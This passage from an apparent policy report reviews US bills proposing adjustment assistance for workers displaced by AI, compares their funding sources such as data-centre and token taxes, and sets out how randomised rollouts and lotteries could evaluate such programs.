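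### Proposals for AI adjustment assistance

Most bills in Congress that address AI's effect on jobs propose no payments. GovAI counts six such bills between March 2025 and March 2026, and their main priorities are better data and support for training. One of them, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, orders a study to design a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program", according to PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*. The bill also adds questions about AI to layoff notices, which entrants never receive.

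Senator Mark Warner went further in July 2026 with the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Workers would not have to show that AI was the sole or primary cause of their difficulties. The Labor Secretary would identify priority groups using indicators that include entry-level hiring, and the bill names recent graduates and entry-level workers facing declining hiring as one such group. Most of the money would go to training, better statistics and grants for employers, but pilot projects could pay unemployment benefits or wage insurance.

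The table compares Warner's funding source with those of other plans that Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

| Sponsor | Who would pay | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Warner | Owners of AI data centres, through a smaller tax break | Training, data, employer grants and pilots |
| Representatives Jacobs, Casar and Foushee | Major AI companies, at 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever raises more | Jobs in construction, infrastructure and care |
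| Senator Wyden | Data-centre owners, and a new excise tax | Partly help for displaced workers |
| Senator Warren | AI companies, partly according to their data centres' energy use | Investment in workers |
| Senator Sanders | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, through a one-off 50% tax | Shares in the companies for Americans |

(Tokens are the small units of text or other data that AI models process.)

Warner's funding could run out quickly. A company can now deduct the full cost of new data-centre equipment from its taxable profit in the first year, a rule called bonus depreciation. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on servers every year and has to deduct each purchase evenly over five years instead. At a 21% tax rate, it pays $168 million more in the first year. But each purchase also gives it a $200 million deduction in each of the next four years, which cuts its tax by $42 million a year.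 The extra revenue therefore falls to $126 million in the second year, then $84 million, $42 million and nothing. The fund would keep a good income only if spending on data centres kept growing fast, and Congress would still have to approve the use of the money.

The House bill has the opposite problem, because its tax rates rise only when national unemployment passes 5%. If 500,000 more young people were unemployed, the national rate would rise from 4.1% to about 4.4%, and the tax would stay at its lowest rate. Even that might fund a modest allowance. If the taxable revenue were $100 billion, a 3% tax would raise $3 billion, enough to pay about 460,000 people $6,500 each. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models.

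### Building in an evaluation

Evaluators could not assign trade assistance at random because the law entitled every eligible worker to it. A new scheme could avoid this problem if Congress required a comparison group in the law. Warner's bill requires performance measures and a review by the Comptroller General within three years, but not a comparison group.

The simplest method is to have states start the payments at different times. They are unlikely to be ready at the same time anyway, so the government could randomly assign a third of them to begin paying in January, a third in July and a third the following January. Researchers would compare entrants in states that had started with those in states still waiting, as Raymond and Dillon did with GitHub's contract reviews. This comparison is possible only until every state has started.

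Random assignment suits anything in short supply, such as training places. If 15,000 eligible people apply for 7,500 places, a lottery is a fair way to choose, and the people who miss out form the comparison group. Both groups have to be large because young people's earnings vary widely. If yearly earnings typically differ from the average by $20,000, researchers need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of $1,000. Researchers should compare everyone who won a place with everyone who didn't, including winners who never turned up, because the keenest winners would probably have done well without the course.

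Such tests can save money. An evaluation covering 2019 to 2021 found that a Danish trainee scheme for unemployed graduates did not get them into work any faster, according to a minister's answer to the Danish parliament.

A lottery among individuals cannot show whether the winners took jobs from the losers. In a French trial of job-search help for educated young people, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested for this by randomly varying the share of job-seekers in each area who were offered help. They found that part of the participants' gain came at the expense of others nearby.

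Follow-up should last at least ten years, as it did in Hyman's study of trade assistance. States already collect wage records each quarter, so using them to follow people costs far less than interviews. But authority for Warner's programs would expire after five years, so Congress would have to pay for the later analysis in advance. Congress could also set a permanent cut-off, for example by covering only people who left education after a certain date. Those who just missed it would then serve as a comparison group for the full ten years.
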